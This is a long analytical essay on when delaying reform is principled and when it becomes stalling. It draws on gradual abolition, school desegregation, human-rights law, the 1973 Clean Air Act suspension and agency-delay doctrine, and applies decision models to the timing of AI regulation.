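The ban of 1807 stopped the slave trade but left about 800,000 people enslaved in the British colonies. When abolitionists founded a national society in 1823, they put "Mitigation and Gradual Abolition" in its name. That year the Commons resolved to adopt "effectual and decisive measures" to improve the condition of the enslaved. According to Hansard, the foreign secretary, George Canning, presented the government's programme in March 1824. The programme again relied largely on the colonial assemblies.

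Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked this approach in her 1824 pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She believed slaveholders were content to hear abolitionists ask for gradual emancipation, because it left their property safe for the present. She predicted that the public would become indifferent to emancipation over a long wait. People, she argued, would make sacrifices to end a crime, but not to make it slightly milder by some unknown date. She urged readers to stop buying sugar grown by enslaved people, which they could do without waiting for Parliament.

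Events after 1792 partly support her view. Many petitions had arrived that spring, but public pressure then faded, though the war and the fear of revolution were also major reasons. Thomas Clarkson, a founder of the campaign, wrote in 1808 that gradual abolitionists had been the "most dangerous enemies of our cause".

But gradualism did win votes. In 1792, only 125 members opposed adding the word "gradually", while 230 supported the amended motion. Beilby Porteus, an abolitionist bishop, thought Wilberforce should have asked for gradual abolition from the start. Some later historians agree that a better parliamentary manager could have attracted the moderates and passed a law as early as 1793. On this view, the abolitionists erred by letting Dundas define "gradual".

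Both arguments can be right, because a moderate demand may win more votes but inspire less effort afterwards. A gradualist law that sets a date needs only the votes, while a resolution like that of 1792 also needs supporters who are still paying attention years later. Heyrick had good reason to doubt there would be enough of them.

In 1830 the Birmingham women's anti-slavery society threatened to withhold its donation unless the national society dropped the word "gradual", which it did. Parliament passed an emancipation law three years later. Heyrick's followers do not deserve all the credit, since a large uprising of enslaved people in Jamaica and a reform of the House of Commons also happened in those three years.

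### Reforms with a date in the law

Several governments did end slavery or the slave trade on a schedule. Unlike Dundas, they wrote the schedule into law.

| Law | When freedom or the ban came | Who waited |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1780 | At age 28, for children born to enslaved mothers after the law passed | Those children, while people already enslaved had no date at all |
| Denmark, 1792 | The slave trade became illegal in January 1803 | Africans whom traders could still take for ten years |
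| New York, 1799 | At 28 for men and 25 for women, if born after 4 July 1799 | Those children, while people born earlier had no date until a law of 1817 promised them freedom in 1827 |
| Britain, 1833 | For children under six, on 1 August 1834; for others, after an "apprenticeship" ending in 1838 or 1840 | Nearly everyone aged six or over |

These laws had a great advantage over the Commons resolution of 1792 because their deadlines took effect even if politicians did nothing more. A Pennsylvanian born to an enslaved mother in April 1780 became legally free in 1808 without another vote, but a child born two months earlier could remain a slave for life.

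Owners also had years to avoid the loss. Some Pennsylvanians took pregnant women out of the state so that their children would not qualify for freedom, until the legislature banned the practice in 1788. New York owners illegally sold people to the South, where no law would free them. Denmark's ban took effect on the planned date, but everyone knew in advance how long they had left to buy people. According to McCarthy, Danish traders took more people from Africa in the ten years leading up to the ban than ever before.

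When northern American legislatures ended slavery gradually, they in effect made the children of enslaved people pay most of the cost of their own freedom. In *Philanthropy at Bargain Prices* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that these laws cost owners very little, because a child's unpaid work until the mid-twenties covered the expense of raising that child.

Britain compensated the owners more openly. Parliament paid them £20 million and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. It also made those people work for their former owners without wages for up to 45 hours a week. This was to last until August 1840 for field workers and August 1838 for others. Supporters of this "apprenticeship" said it would prepare people for freedom and keep the plantations running.

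Antigua and Bermuda skipped apprenticeship and freed all enslaved people in August 1834. Antigua's sugar industry did not collapse, which weakened the claim that the delay was necessary. But Antigua is an imperfect comparison for Jamaica, because planters owned most of Antigua's land and freed people there had few other ways to make a living. Jamaica had far more unused land, so its planters had more reason to fear that their workers would leave.

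Apprenticeship ended on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker merchant from Birmingham, had toured the islands and returned with accounts of floggings and of workhouses where apprentices had to walk a treadmill. British campaigners demanded an end to the system. Colonial assemblies also worried about unrest if they freed the domestic servants that August and left the field workers bound. Parliament had appointed special magistrates to protect apprentices, so Sturge and others could compare the protections in the law with how apprentices were treated. They could not have checked Dundas's gradualism this way, because it had never produced a law.

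### "All deliberate speed"

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that segregated public schools violated the Constitution. It left the remedy to a second decision, *Brown II*, in May 1955. There it told local federal courts to see that Black children entered desegregated schools "with all deliberate speed".

On paper, *Brown II* allowed only principled delay. Districts had to start promptly, and those that wanted more time had to prove that they needed it and would comply in good faith "at the earliest practicable date". Judges could consider practical problems with buildings, transport, staff and school boundaries, but they could not let constitutional principles give way "simply because of disagreement with them".

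The Court set no final date, though, and provided no penalty for a district that did nothing. Black families had to sue their school boards one at a time, often before judges who disliked the ruling, and some parents who sued lost their jobs. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), Gerald Rosenberg collected figures on the results for the eleven states of the former Confederacy.

| School year | Share of Black pupils attending school with any white pupils |
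|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1960–61 | 0.16% |
| 1962–63 | 0.45% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% |

A Black child who began school in the South in 1954 and graduated twelve years later very probably never shared a classroom with a white child. The desegregation figures overstate the districts' progress, because they count a Black pupil as desegregated even if the school had only one white pupil.

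Practical difficulties cannot explain why so little changed. Washington and Baltimore had dropped formal segregation in September 1954, before the Court said how quickly schools had to desegregate. Southern states created new obstacles. Many gave officials the power to assign each pupil individually, and the officials kept nearly all Black pupils where they were. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools from 1959 to 1964 rather than desegregate them. White children went to a private academy supported by public grants, while most Black children had no school in the county for four years.

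The school board in Little Rock, Arkansas, had a more sympathetic excuse for delay. After it admitted nine Black pupils in 1957, mobs gathered and the president sent in soldiers. The board asked to postpone its desegregation plan for two and a half years, until things were calmer. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court accepted that the board had acted in good faith but refused the delay, because the state's governor and legislature had stirred up the resistance. The board was part of the same state, so it could not use their conduct as a reason to deny children their rights.

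### King's answer to "wait"

In April 1963 eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, called Martin Luther King's protests against segregation "unwise and untimely". They thought he should give the newly elected city government a chance. King replied in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that for Black Americans "this 'Wait' has almost always meant 'Never.'"

King accepted some delays. He explained that his own movement had postponed its Birmingham protests until after the mayoral election, and again until after the run-off, so that the protests would not cloud the issues. Those delays had a stated reason and ended when it no longer applied. He objected that the city's merchants had already promised to take down their segregation signs, but most of the signs had stayed up or soon returned. People who had done very little during the last delay were asking him to trust that time would bring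 change.

He also disputed the belief that time itself brings progress. Time is neutral, he wrote, and people who oppose a change can use it as well as those who support it. Jenkinson had argued from the same belief in 1792, when he expected the slave trade to die out by itself very soon. Over the next sixteen years, by Mullen's count, British ships took about 217,000 more captives to Jamaica alone.

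### What finally moved the numbers

Southern school districts began to integrate when delay put their federal money at risk. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government sue school districts and withhold money from those that discriminated. A year later Congress greatly increased federal spending on schools, so poor southern districts had much more to lose. Within two school years of that increase, the share of the South's Black pupils who attended school with white pupils had risen from 2.3 to 16.9 per cent. Rosenberg concludes that the courts achieved little until Congress and the president acted.

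The Supreme Court then changed what districts had to prove. New Kent County in Virginia let families choose between its formerly white school and its Black school. After three years, no white child had chosen the Black school, and 85 per cent of Black children still attended it. In *Green v. County School Board* (1968), the Court held that offering a choice was not enough and required a plan that "promises realistically to work now".

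In 1969 the Nixon administration supported giving some thirty Mississippi school districts more time to desegregate. The Supreme Court refused in *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education*, ruling that the standard of "all deliberate speed" was no longer permissible and ordering the districts to end their dual systems "at once". Many did so within months, in the middle of a school year.

The share of Black pupils in school with white pupils rose from 32 to 86 per cent between the autumns of 1968 and 1970. The effects of the rulings and the money are hard to separate, since each made the other more credible. But districts that had argued for fifteen years that they needed more time were able to desegregate quickly.

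The sudden end of school segregation also did harm. School boards closed many Black schools and dismissed or demoted Black teachers and principals, and in parts of Mississippi most white families left for private academies. The boards had had fifteen years to prepare, and an earlier start might have allowed a better transition. Black pupils and teachers suffered because the boards had not used that time.

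### How far the comparison with regulation goes

Nobody needed more research to learn that slavery was wrong, so Pitt could say that expediency would not justify the slave trade "for one unnecessary hour". Southern school boards learned nothing in the 1950s that they needed to know before admitting a Black child. But a regulator deciding how to test hiring software may not know which errors the software makes or whether a test will catch them, and it may find out by waiting.

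The difference is smaller once a government has enacted the rule, because the main uncertainty left is how to carry it out. The gradualists of 1792 also claimed to be arguing only about means. Much of their case rested on predictions about birth rates and smuggling, which Pitt answered with his own figures.

The harm done by a late AI rule is not comparable to that of slavery or segregation, but in all three cases the people waiting for reform tend to have little say in its timing. Enslaved Africans could not vote for Parliament, and southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, so those who set the timetable seldom answered to them. People rejected by a hiring system can usually vote, but they may never learn that software rejected them, and they are unlikely to lobby over the deadline for testing it.

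These cases are also weak evidence of how often delay turns into stalling. Historians study Dundas and *Brown II* because the delays were long and the consequences terrible, and they rarely write about a regulation that started two years late and then worked. The cases also don't show that a fixed date is always best. Denmark kept its date, but its slave traders used the interval to take more people than before.

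## How does law tell inability from unwillingness?

In *Brown II*, the US Supreme Court required school boards to prove they needed more time, but it said little about what would count as proof. Lawyers in other fields have had to be more exact. United Nations experts ask whether a poor government is unable to build clinics or prefers to spend the money on something else. In 1973, American judges had to decide whether carmakers were unable to build a cleaner car in time.

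### Progressive realisation

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is a 1966 treaty on rights such as health, housing, food and education. Because few governments could provide all of these at once, Article 2 obliges each state to "take steps", using "the maximum of its available resources", towards "achieving progressively the full realization" of the rights. Lawyers call this *progressive realisation*.

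In its General Comment No. 3 of 1990, the committee of experts that supervises the treaty said that a state must start taking steps within a reasonably short time of joining, even if it is poor, and that those steps must be "deliberate, concrete and targeted". Under this interpretation, a government cannot read "progressively" as "when convenient".

The committee also set a minimum standard, the *minimum core*. If a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic schooling, the committee presumes that the state is breaking the treaty. The state can answer that it lacks the money, but it must show that it has made "every effort" to use all its resources and to meet these minimum needs first. The committee counts foreign aid among those resources, so a government that turns down aid will find it harder to make this argument. Even a state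 that proves it lacks the money must track how many people go without, plan how to reach them and protect the most vulnerable through low-cost, targeted programmes.

Ten years later, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights applied these ideas to health. Its *CESCR General Comment No. 14* (2000) adds a "strong presumption" against backward steps. A state that deliberately cuts a health service must prove that it first considered all the alternatives and that it is making full use of its resources. The committee also tells readers to "distinguish the inability from the unwillingness" of a state to comply. An unwilling state has money or staff that it will not use for health, while a state that claims to be unable must show that it used what it had.

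South Africa wrote progressive realisation into its 1996 constitution, and its Constitutional Court applied the idea to a cautious phase-in in *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002). A dose of nevirapine for mother and newborn greatly reduced the risk of mothers passing on HIV at birth, and the manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years. The government limited this use in public hospitals to two pilot sites in each province. It said that it needed to study the programme first, and that most hospitals lacked the staff to test and counsel mothers.

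The court accepted part of this excuse. Hospitals without counsellors could not yet run the full programme, so the court held the government to a dynamic duty to work on extending testing and counselling to them. But other hospitals already had doctors and counsellors, and only the government's restriction stopped them from giving the drug. The court ordered the government to lift that restriction without delay.

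The nevirapine case was unusually clear because the drug was free and the government had created the obstacle. Elsewhere, critics find the doctrine vague. When the committee was nearly fifteen years old, the legal scholar Coomans wrote that there was still no common understanding of what these rights mean or what states owe. Nobody has settled how much a country must spend on health before it has reached its "maximum", and a finance minister can always point to other worthwhile uses for the money. The South African judges declined to define a minimum core, partly because they thought courts were poorly equipped to work out what it should contain. Progressive realisation is therefore more useful for identifying a government that does nothing or goes backwards than for showing that a government already doing something could do more.

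### The one-year escape hatch in the Clean Air Act

American carmakers faced a more precise demand. The 1970 amendments to the federal air pollution law required them to cut emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by 1975 (summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*, 2013). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned this into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

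No carmaker could do this yet, and Congress knew it. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why Congress had lost patience. Earlier laws had required only what existing technology could achieve. A cabinet secretary testified in 1967 that under this approach the technology had "tended to meander along" until regulators pushed it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case was settled.

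Congress also provided what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of EPA could suspend the limits for one year, but only after making four findings:

- A suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The company had made "all good faith efforts" to comply.
- The company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
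- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

A carmaker could get extra time only if it had tried hard to comply and still could not. Because of the Academy's study, EPA did not have to rely only on what the industry told it.

In the spring of 1972 Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester applied for the extra year. William Ruckelshaus, who ran EPA, refused on 12 May because the companies had not persuaded him that the technology was unavailable.

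The evidence came from 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had gone 50,000 miles, so EPA's staff predicted how the best cars would perform later. All of these used a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that burns off pollutants. The basic formula was

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

For one Chrysler car, running on the fuel EPA expected drivers to have, this gave 0.27 × 0.67 = 0.18 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, less than half the limit. But a factor of 0.67 means that the car gets cleaner as it ages. The Academy had used a factor of 2.5, which would have put the same car at 0.68 grams, well over the limit. EPA reached its low figures partly by assuming that owners would replace the converter once, and it left out some readings that it blamed on faults elsewhere in the Chrysler. General Motors had hardly tested the most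 promising kind of converter, so EPA assumed that it would work as well on a General Motors engine as it had in tests mainly on Fords.

### Who had to prove what

Four of the companies appealed, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to EPA. Judge Harold Leventhal's opinion divided the burden of proof according to who held the information.

The carmakers had the test results, so they had to produce them, and the results showed that no car had passed. EPA wanted something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt that the technology was unavailable, but the court required only that this be more likely than not. EPA could still respond by predicting that the cars would pass in time. But the agency had devised the prediction method and understood it best, so it had to show that the method was reliable. The court found that it relied on too many unexplained assumptions.

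The court also rejected some of the industry's arguments. It said technology could count as "available" even if it wasn't ready in 1972, because engineers could keep improving a design until production began. It also said the technology was available if carmakers could meet the basic demand for new cars, even if they had to drop some models and buyers who wanted powerful engines had less choice.

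The certainty EPA needed depended on how much harm a mistake would do. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued for refusing the suspension because a wrong refusal was easier to correct. EPA could relax the limits later if nobody could meet them, but it could not undo the extra pollution from a one-year suspension that carmakers turned out not to need.

Leventhal thought relaxing the limits at the last minute would do serious harm. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors, and cars with strict pollution controls drove less well. If EPA relaxed the limits to help the slowest company, Ford would be left with a cleaner car that fewer people wanted. But the extra pollution from a one-year suspension looked small. According to the Academy, 1974 models would already emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbon and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Strict limits might even make the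 air dirtier for a while if buyers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

The judges used no formula, but their reasoning can be put into one. Let *p* be the probability that the technology will be ready, *D* the cost of wrongly denying the extra year and *G* the cost of wrongly granting it. Denying it is the better choice only if

(1 − *p*) × *D* < *p* × *G*, or *p* > *D* / (*D* + *G*).

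If a wrong denial does as much harm as a wrong grant, EPA should refuse when readiness is more likely than not. If a wrong denial does nine times as much harm, EPA should refuse only when it is more than 90 per cent sure of readiness.

This way of setting the burden favours large industries, because *D* grows with the number of jobs at stake. About one American job in seven depended on cars, and the court gave this weight even though it admitted that EPA would never really shut the industry down. A small manufacturer with the same technical problem would have had a weaker case. Leventhal limited the advantage by stressing that the ruling supported only one extra year. In his view, a narrow "safety valve" made it fairer to enforce the final deadline strictly.

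Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with sending the case back but doubted that judges could assess deterioration factors at all. He would have required EPA to let its critics question its method before it decided. His approach is sensible for anyone judging a technical excuse from outside, because it is often easier to see whether experts had a chance to challenge a claim than to check the claim.

### One more year, with conditions

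Ruckelshaus held new hearings and granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints his reasons. Using an improved method, his staff now calculated that carmakers could be confident of meeting the original limits on cars making up 66 per cent of sales. The figure was 93 per cent for General Motors, 55 per cent for Ford and zero for Chrysler. Ruckelshaus did not think this was enough to meet basic demand.

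Ruckelshaus was more worried about production. The industry would have to make more than ten million converters in the first year, with no experience of mass-producing them. He said he might have discounted warnings about this if they had come only from carmakers, who wanted the delay. But one converter supplier gave the same warning "in the strongest terms" and another agreed more mildly. Suppliers stood to lose sales if EPA put off the limits, so he gave their evidence extra weight.

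For the extra year, he set interim limits that were stricter than the 1974 limits nationwide and stricter still in California, which bought about a tenth of all new cars.

| Grams per mile | No controls | 1974 national limit | 1975 interim, national | 1975 interim, California | Original 1975 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 28 | 15 | 9 | 3.4 |

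The national interim limits delivered more than half of the improvement still required after 1974. The California limits were low enough to force every carmaker to put converters on the passenger cars it sold there. The industry's lack of production experience had justified the delay. The extra year in California gave carmakers that experience, and Ruckelshaus said he was holding Ford and General Motors to their promise to use it.

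The good faith requirement was harder to apply. Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much for each dollar of sales. In September 1972 it chose a converter supplier whose product it had never tested in a vehicle, and passed over Engelhard Industries, whose converters had done best in Chrysler's own tests. Engelhard believed that Chrysler was punishing it for telling EPA that the technology worked. EPA obtained six volumes of Chrysler's documents by subpoena and found that price had been a dominant reason for the choice, which saved about $5 a car.

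Ruckelshaus still accepted, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had acted in good faith. A finding of bad faith could have closed the company in 1975 and put many innocent employees out of work. EPA had no smaller penalty to impose under this test, so it gave Chrysler the benefit of the doubt.

Ruckelshaus also left the carmakers' earlier choices out of his finding of good faith. Honda had built an engine that easily met the limits without a converter, but American carmakers said it was too late to adopt it widely. Ruckelshaus thought large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have complied if the industry had started work on such engines early in 1971. He called the slowness "disturbing and frustrating", but he did not call it bad faith because he was judging with hindsight. Edmund Muskie, the Senate's leading sponsor of the 1970 law, was less forgiving. At the hearing on the decision,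 he demanded to know what the industry had done in the past three years.

### What happened after the suspension

Carmakers went further than EPA had required and put converters on most 1975 models nationwide, partly because an engine with a converter could be tuned to use less fuel, which mattered after the 1973 oil embargo. The breakdown in production that Ruckelshaus had feared did not happen. But the companies could leave converters off difficult models, so their success does not prove that he was wrong to avoid a nationwide requirement.

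Congress and EPA postponed the final deadline three times. In 1974 Congress moved the full cuts from 1976 to 1977 models. EPA then allowed another year because it feared that converters gave off sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress postponed the cuts again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Leventhal had treated 1976 as absolute, but it was absolute only for EPA, because Congress could change its own law without making the four findings.

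The first extra year comes close to a principled delay because the constraint was real, the industry had to work on removing it, and drivers bought much cleaner cars in the meantime. The later extensions are harder to judge. Carmakers kept making progress and the energy crisis was real, but Congress no longer required each company to show that it needed the time.

### When an agency itself is slow

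Sometimes the regulator itself delays. American law requires federal agencies to decide matters "within a reasonable time" and lets courts order them to act. Courts usually apply the test from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had allowed the telephone company AT&T a return of up to 10 per cent on its interstate and foreign services. In 1978 AT&T earned between 9.89 and 10.22 per cent, depending on the method of calculation. Consumer groups asked the FCC in July 1979 to decide whether AT&T owed its customers money. The FCC collected comments that year and then did nothing for almost five years. Its officials first told a congressman to expect a staff recommendation in the autumn of 1981, then said the summer of 1984, but missed both dates.

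The judges drew six factors from earlier cases:

- A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
- If Congress has set a timetable, it helps to show what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when it threatens health and welfare than when only money is at stake.
- Speeding up one decision may hold up more important work.
- It matters whom the delay harms, and how badly.
- A delay can be unreasonable even if nobody had an improper motive.

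The D.C. Circuit admitted that this standard "sometimes suffers from vagueness" and did not decide whether the FCC had failed to meet it. Instead, it made the FCC give dates for its decisions and report on progress every 60 days. This modest remedy is useful because an agency that has to keep explaining its progress will find it harder to miss another date unnoticed.

A court can also lose patience with delay. In 2002 the same court told the FCC to explain the legal basis for its rules on payments between telephone companies. In 2005 it turned down a company's complaint about delay but invited the company to return if the delay continued. Six years after the original order, the FCC still had not explained its legal basis. The D.C. Circuit (2008) noted that the agency had only ever had to "state the legal justification" for its rules, and gave it four months to do so or lose them.

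A shortage of staff is a much better excuse. *Agency Delay*, a law-journal article, argues that even decades of delay are not unreasonable if an agency lacks the resources for everything Congress has told it to do. A judge who moves one case to the front only pushes others back. This is fair to the agency, but it lets Congress pass a law, give the agency too little money to carry it out, and never have to answer for the delay in court.

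### What the doctrines share

| | Progressive realisation | Clean Air Act suspension | Unreasonable agency delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the constraint | The state, if it misses the minimum core or goes backwards | The carmaker, though EPA must support any prediction that the carmaker could comply | The complainant must show that the delay is unreasonable, and the agency is expected to explain it |
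| What effort they must show | Every effort to use available resources, with minimum needs first | All good-faith efforts to comply | No fixed amount, but the agency can point to more urgent work |
| What applies meanwhile | The minimum core where possible, monitoring, planning and help for the most vulnerable | Interim limits | Often nothing new, though judges may demand dates and progress reports |

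In each case, a claim of inability needs evidence, most of which has to come from whoever controls the money, the test results or the staff. The people waiting for protection seldom have to prove that a faster schedule was possible. Complainants in agency cases come closest to having to prove this, which may help explain why agencies so often get more time.

The doctrines differ most over what happens during the delay. The treaty committee and EPA both excused only the part of a duty that a constraint blocked. An American agency, however, can leave the whole matter undecided while it catches up with other work.

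### Where these tests fit AI rules badly

Carmakers knew they had to reach 0.41 grams, but the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems, and harmonised standards are supposed to specify what such words mean. Until someone agrees how to measure accuracy in a hiring tool, for example, a company cannot prove that it is unable to comply, nor can a regulator prove otherwise. The lack of a measure may be a good reason for delay, but the company did not cause it and usually cannot fix it alone, so an inquiry into good-faith effort would have to look at the standards bodies and the governments that gave them the work.

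The court's weighing of mistakes would also be hard to repeat for AI. Leventhal could conclude that a year's delay would do little harm because strict limits already applied to 1974 cars and the Academy had estimated the extra pollution. Laws on discrimination and data protection still cover a hiring tool when an AI rule is late, but they may not require anyone to test it before use. Few people know how many applicants such tools wrongly reject, so *G* in the formula is largely a guess. A regulator that counts only what it can measure will tend to favour delay, because companies can put a figure on their costs.

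Carmakers needed about two years to prepare a new model for production, so a one-year suspension under the Clean Air Act was short relative to their production schedule. An AI developer may replace its model several times in a year, so evidence that nobody could pass a test in January may be out of date by June. That is a reason to review excuses based on inability more often than under the Act.

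Some of Ruckelshaus's methods would work well for AI regulation. Firms that test or audit AI systems are in much the same position as the converter makers, since they earn more if a rule starts on time. If they too say they are not ready, a regulator should give their word more weight than a developer's, but it should allow for their financial interest if they say they have spare capacity.

Progressive realisation fits governments better than companies, but it fits even governments only loosely. The treaty allows time mainly because hospitals and schools cost public money. Making a company test its own software costs the state much less, so a government would need some other reason to go slowly. The presumption against backward steps may not cover postponement, because a government that postpones a rule before it takes effect breaks a promise but does not remove a protection people already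 have.

The largest gap is that these tests generally don't bind legislatures. EPA had to make its four findings because Congress had written them into the law, and *TRAC* applies only to agencies. A parliament that moves its own deadline usually doesn't have to give a court this kind of proof, which benefited carmakers in 1974 and 1977. Outsiders can still ask a parliament for the same evidence, but they need voters or journalists to press for an answer.

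## When is it better to wait for evidence before regulating?

In the Clean Air Act case, nobody disputed that exhaust fumes did harm, but EPA and the carmakers disagreed about whether a cleaner car could be ready in time. Governments that put off AI rules often say instead that they don't yet know how serious a risk is or what would reduce it. Waiting can then be sensible, because a rule aimed at the wrong danger costs money and protects nobody. But if the danger is real, people suffer from it in the meantime.

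### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of the later stage, when the harm is plain but "control has become costly and slow". By then the technology is entrenched, in Collingridge's term, since companies have built products around it, customers rely on it, and many people earn a living from it.

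With the AI Act, the EU ran into the problems of regulating both too early and too late within three years. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) reports that the Commission's 2021 proposal covered only systems built for a specific purpose, because its drafters did not foresee general-purpose models. ChatGPT then gained 100 million users in two months. In the last weeks of negotiation, lawmakers were still arguing about how to regulate models that much of the public already used.

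*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience in regulating risk and concludes that it is real but often milder than it sounds, because a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. If a new factory process releases a pollutant that chemists understand, a regulator can limit the pollutant without knowing much else about the process. Regulators have had more trouble when the cause of the harm was newly discovered, as when chemists found in the 1970s that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators destroyed ozone. They have also struggled with loosely defined technologies, which according to the article include AI.

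How much a government needs to learn before regulating depends on the risk. A hiring tool that rejects women does a kind of harm that courts have dealt with for decades, even if the software is new. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI system that escapes its developers' control. The argument for waiting for more evidence is therefore weaker for the hiring tool.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could notice quickly and fix cheaply. He favoured building systems from many small units rather than a few huge ones, because this makes it easier to change course.

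### Learning by small steps

Collingridge built on older arguments for gradual reform. In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper opposed redesigning a whole society from a blueprint. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which Econlib's *fine tuning policy* describes as making small adjustments, learning from the results and adjusting again. A government might reform health insurance or the courts, but not everything at once. If a plan of this size goes wrong, Popper wrote, "the damage is not very great".

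The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials had no real alternative to making policy in small steps. In *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), he imagined an administrator drawing up a policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against all of them. Nobody can do this for a complex problem, so in practice officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one and correct it later. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well.

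Popper and Lindblom defended small steps rather than inaction. A government that takes a small step sees what happens, while one that waits depends on somebody else to find out. Their argument also applies only when mistakes are small and reversible. A city that tries a new bus timetable can bring back the old one next month, but nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that happens only once.

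### A simple model of waiting

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would make companies redesign their products at a one-time cost of *K*. If the risk is real, the rule prevents harm worth *h* every year. The government thinks the probability that the risk is real is *p*. If it waits a year, it has a probability *q* of finding out whether it is.

If the government acts now and the rule matters for *T* years, the expected net benefit is

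*pTh* − *K*.

If it waits and learns that the risk is real, it adopts the rule for the remaining *T* − 1 years. If it learns that the risk is not real, it never imposes the cost. And if it learns nothing, it adopts the rule anyway, assuming that the rule is still worthwhile on the old odds. The expected net benefit of waiting is

*qp*[(*T* − 1)*h* − *K*] + (1 − *q*)[*p*(*T* − 1)*h* − *K*].

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better only when

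*q*(1 − *p*)*K* > *ph*.

The left side is the chance of discovering a false alarm, multiplied by the cost that discovery would save. The right side is the harm the government should expect during the year of waiting.

Suppose the rule costs 10, the harm would be 20 a year for ten years, and there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is real.

| Chance of learning the truth in a year | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
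|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 0% | 30 | 26 | −4 |

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much people learn during the year. A government that asks for more evidence but pays nobody to collect it is in the bottom row of the table, and it has also neglected its dynamic duty to find out.

If research doesn't settle the question in the first year, the government faces the same choice again, so a high *q* could justify waiting a second and a third time. But each year without an answer is a reason to doubt that *q* was high. If a ministry puts the chance of learning the truth at 60 per cent a year, the chance of three years without an answer is only about 6 per cent. A ministry that still has no answer by then has probably overestimated how likely its research was to find one.

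With these costs, if the chance that the risk is real exceeds one in three, acting now is better than waiting, even for perfect research.

The model rests on the assumption that the rule is worth its cost on today's evidence. That suits an accepted obligation, because the legislature has already judged it worth the cost. For a rule that nobody has adopted, the chance that the risk is real may be much lower. If that chance were only 4 per cent, the rule would prevent expected harm of 8 at a cost of 10, and the government would be right to wait for more evidence.

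The model also assumes that companies can't get the cost back. Suppose the rule instead cost 1 a year for ten years. The government could then adopt it now, prevent expected harm of 4 in the first year at a cost of 1, and repeal it if the risk turned out not to exist. Economists who study "real options" make the same point about business investment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) explains that a company has a reason to wait when it cannot undo an uncertain investment. So a company that wants a rule delayed for lack of evidence should be able to show how much of the cost would be wasted if the rule were later repealed.

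### Irreversible harm, rising costs and discounting

So far, a year of delay has meant only one year of harm. But delay might also make later harm impossible to prevent, for example if hospitals come to depend so heavily on a faulty system that no rule can remove it. Let *r* be the chance of this happening when the risk is real. For a government certain to learn the truth within a year, waiting is then worth 34 × (1 − *r*). This is less than 30 if *r* is above about 12 per cent, so even a fairly small chance of permanent harm can outweigh the benefit of learning the truth.

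An exercise on climate policy in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better when they learn slowly and the climate could pass a tipping point soon.

Entrenchment can also raise the cost of a rule. If the government is certain to learn whether the danger is real, waiting remains the better choice until the cost triples from 10 to 30, because companies would pay it only if it is. But if the chance of learning is 50 per cent, waiting only breaks even at the original cost, and any increase makes it the worse choice.

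Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits the later they come. It slightly favours waiting here, because companies pay for the rule a year later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the chance of learning needed for waiting to break even falls from 50 to about 46 per cent. The effect is much larger when the harm is far in the future. At that rate, harm worth 100 in fifty years counts as less than 9 today, so a government that discounts heavily can make the harm from almost any delay look small.

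The model adds up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person, so a delay that is efficient on these figures can still be unfair to the people who bear the risk.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

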